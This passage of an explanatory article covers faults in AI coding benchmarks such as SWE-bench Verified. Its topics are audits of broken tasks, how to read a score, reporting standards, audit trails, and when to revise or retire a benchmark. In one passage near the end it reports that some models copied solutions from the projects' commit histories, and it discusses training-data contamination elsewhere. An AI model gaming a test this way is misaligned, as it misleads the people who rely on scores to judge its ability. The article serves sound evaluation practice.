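The old score is still worth examining because many published scores come from benchmarks with known faults. A score of 80.3% on the 731 original public tasks means the model passed 587 of them. The engineers in OpenAI's July 2026 audit judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

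Weak tests can explain some of these passes. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the model passed all 69, at least 36 passes remain on tasks with another main fault, such as tests that are too strict or a description that omits a requirement or misleads the model. The audit's AI agents found fewer broken tasks, which gives smaller numbers:

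| | Engineers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 249 | 200 |
| Sound tasks | 482 | 531 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 105 | 56 |
| Tasks with weak tests as the main fault | about 69 | about 30 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other main faults | about 36 | about 26 |

The model could pass the tasks with other main faults only through inference, luck or recall, or by finding the fix during the run. The score can't be used to tell which of these happened. Some of the 249 tasks may be sound, since the engineers reviewed only suspicious ones, and a broken task can have weak tests as well as its main fault. Both would reduce the number of passes left to explain.

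Even if 30% of the tasks are broken, the highest possible score is still 100%, not 70%, as long as the gold patches pass. In OpenAI's audit, "broken" means that the grade may not match the quality of the patch, not that the task is impossible to pass. Weak tests make a task easier, and a model can pass an overly strict test by guessing what it requires.

The broken tasks also make the score hard to interpret, because the model's true success rate on the 482 sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It is 100% if the model solved every sound task and passed 105 broken ones, and 70% if it passed all 249 broken tasks and solved only 338 sound ones.

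### What to report

A reader needs more than a percentage to interpret a score or compare it with another. A complete report includes:

- The version of the benchmark and of its grading software. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5% on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria.
- The scaffold and its version, and the model's reasoning effort. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found three submissions to SWE-bench Verified that named the same scaffold and model but resolved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.
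- The number of attempts at each task, and any rule for repeating them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.
- The number of tasks and the interval around the score.
- Any tasks the tester excluded, with the reason. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.
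- A second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, for instance without the tasks that an audit or a memorization screen has flagged. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that their automated audit had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, average performance rose by 9.9% and some models changed rank.

The tester should choose the cleaner subset before seeing the results, so as not to look for faults mainly in the tasks the model failed.

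The main result for Claude Opus 5 could read: "Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort, in Claude Code 2.1.278, resolved 638 of 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 (99.4%, 95% interval 98.4 to 99.8), with one run per task, a 50-minute limit and no network access except to the model." A second score could cover only the tasks on which a screen found no sign of memorization.

Changes in the grader can affect comparisons even when the tasks stay the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines a customer-service benchmark on which the same models ran in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one general. The models scored much lower in the general scaffold, and the paper traces the gap to the grader. Public leaderboards collect results over many months, during which scaffolds and graders may change every few weeks.

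To compare two systems, a tester should publish the result for every task. The useful numbers are *b*, the number of tasks that only the first system solved, and *c*, the number that only the second solved. As a rule of thumb, the difference is significant at the 5% level if |*b* − *c*| is greater than 1.96√(*b* + *c*). In Dan and colleagues' scaffold comparison, Kimi K3 solved 6 tasks only with Pi and 17 only with OpenCode. The difference of 11 exceeds the threshold of 9.4, even though the two scores, 96.0% and 97.7%, have overlapping intervals.

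### The case for an audit trail

The audit trail Ganhotra proposed in November 2026 goes further than this list, because it would also cover hidden requirements and leakage checks. Ganhotra argues that companies choose products using scores they can't check. In one example, an engineering director sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the fixes in training, or that OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark for frontier models.

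Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them.

OpenAI also didn't publish labels for individual tasks after its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. With those labels and the model's result on each task, anyone could count how many of the solved tasks behind the 80.3% score are sound. The range of 70% to 100% would then shrink to a single figure, if the labels were right.

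The leakage checks in an audit trail need a comparison group. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 31.7% of the benchmark issues it examined named a file that the real fix edits, but so did 28.6% of the comparison issues. People who report bugs often name files, so the 31.7% figure alone isn't evidence of a problem particular to the benchmark.

The main objection to publishing labels and repairs for each task is that this exposes the tasks further, and a company could train on them, deliberately or by accident. An explanation such as "the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`" gives away what a model would otherwise have to guess. Publishing logs exposes even more. Dan and colleagues released all 5,778 attempts from their scaffold comparison, and about 5,400 of these passed, which adds an average of eight working solutions per task to the public internet.

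But logs also let outsiders check a benchmark in ways that scores alone don't allow. SWE-bench published the logs of leaderboard submissions, and CAISI notes that this let outsiders measure the effect of leftover repository history after somebody discovered it.

Publishing a list of task numbers, types of fault and results gives a model little help, because the fixes for public tasks are already online. Publishing the explanations, repaired tests and logs is much riskier because they reveal more. CAISI suggests that developers could share solution data only on request, and that evaluators could publish logs for a representative sample of tasks. Auditors could likewise publish full explanations for a random sample of their labels, which would let outsiders estimate how often the labels are wrong without exposing the whole benchmark.

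### When to revise a benchmark and when to retire it

Any change that could alter a grade should create a new version of the benchmark, with its own leaderboard. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, proposes a public log of repairs and retired tasks. It also proposes labeling submissions whose developers tuned their prompts on the development tasks or whose systems had been exposed to the benchmark.

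If only a benchmark's grading software changes, its maintainers can regrade saved patches. If the task descriptions change, the models have to redo the tasks, because they might write different patches. Old scores can't be converted with a simple formula. Cognition's listed scores for six models fell by between 9 and 26 points from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0, and the model SWE-2 dropped from third place to last.

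High scores alone aren't a good reason to retire a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports 15 faulty tasks and 20 with shortcuts in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research. Many of these faults were hard to find when weaker agents failed before reaching them. The best agent still scored 100% after the repairs, but the benchmark remained useful for comparing reliability, efficiency and scaffolds. Similarly, in Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used half as much text per solved task with the Pi scaffold as with mini-swe-agent and scored only 1.5 points lower. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* also suggests using the repaired CORE-Bench to test new versions of a product, since a failure on a task that all recent systems solve is worth investigating.

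Removing the easy tasks doesn't help a benchmark rank the leading systems, because a paired comparison already ignores tasks on which both systems have the same result. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten submissions all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. *Coding Agents Have Converged* scored the top 30 on only the 209 tasks that distinguish the top 20. The gap between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the paper still couldn't separate any submission from the next one.

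Adding more tasks of the same kind would also be inefficient. The paper estimates that distinguishing a typical pair of top systems with adjacent ranks would take roughly 26,000 tasks. About 900 would be enough if one system did better on 60% of the tasks where the two systems' results differ. Benchmark builders therefore need tasks that reveal consistent differences between systems, which may require including different kinds of work.

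Whether to repair or retire a benchmark depends on what is wrong with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The second version removes those histories, so this reason for dropping the benchmark no longer applies.

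Repairing a task can't undo contamination, because the task's solution remains in the model's training data. Contamination was one reason OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. A contaminated benchmark can still help a team compare scaffolds for the same model or notice when a product gets worse, but it shouldn't be the main evidence that a new model can solve problems it hasn't seen. For that purpose, OpenAI now recommends tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation.
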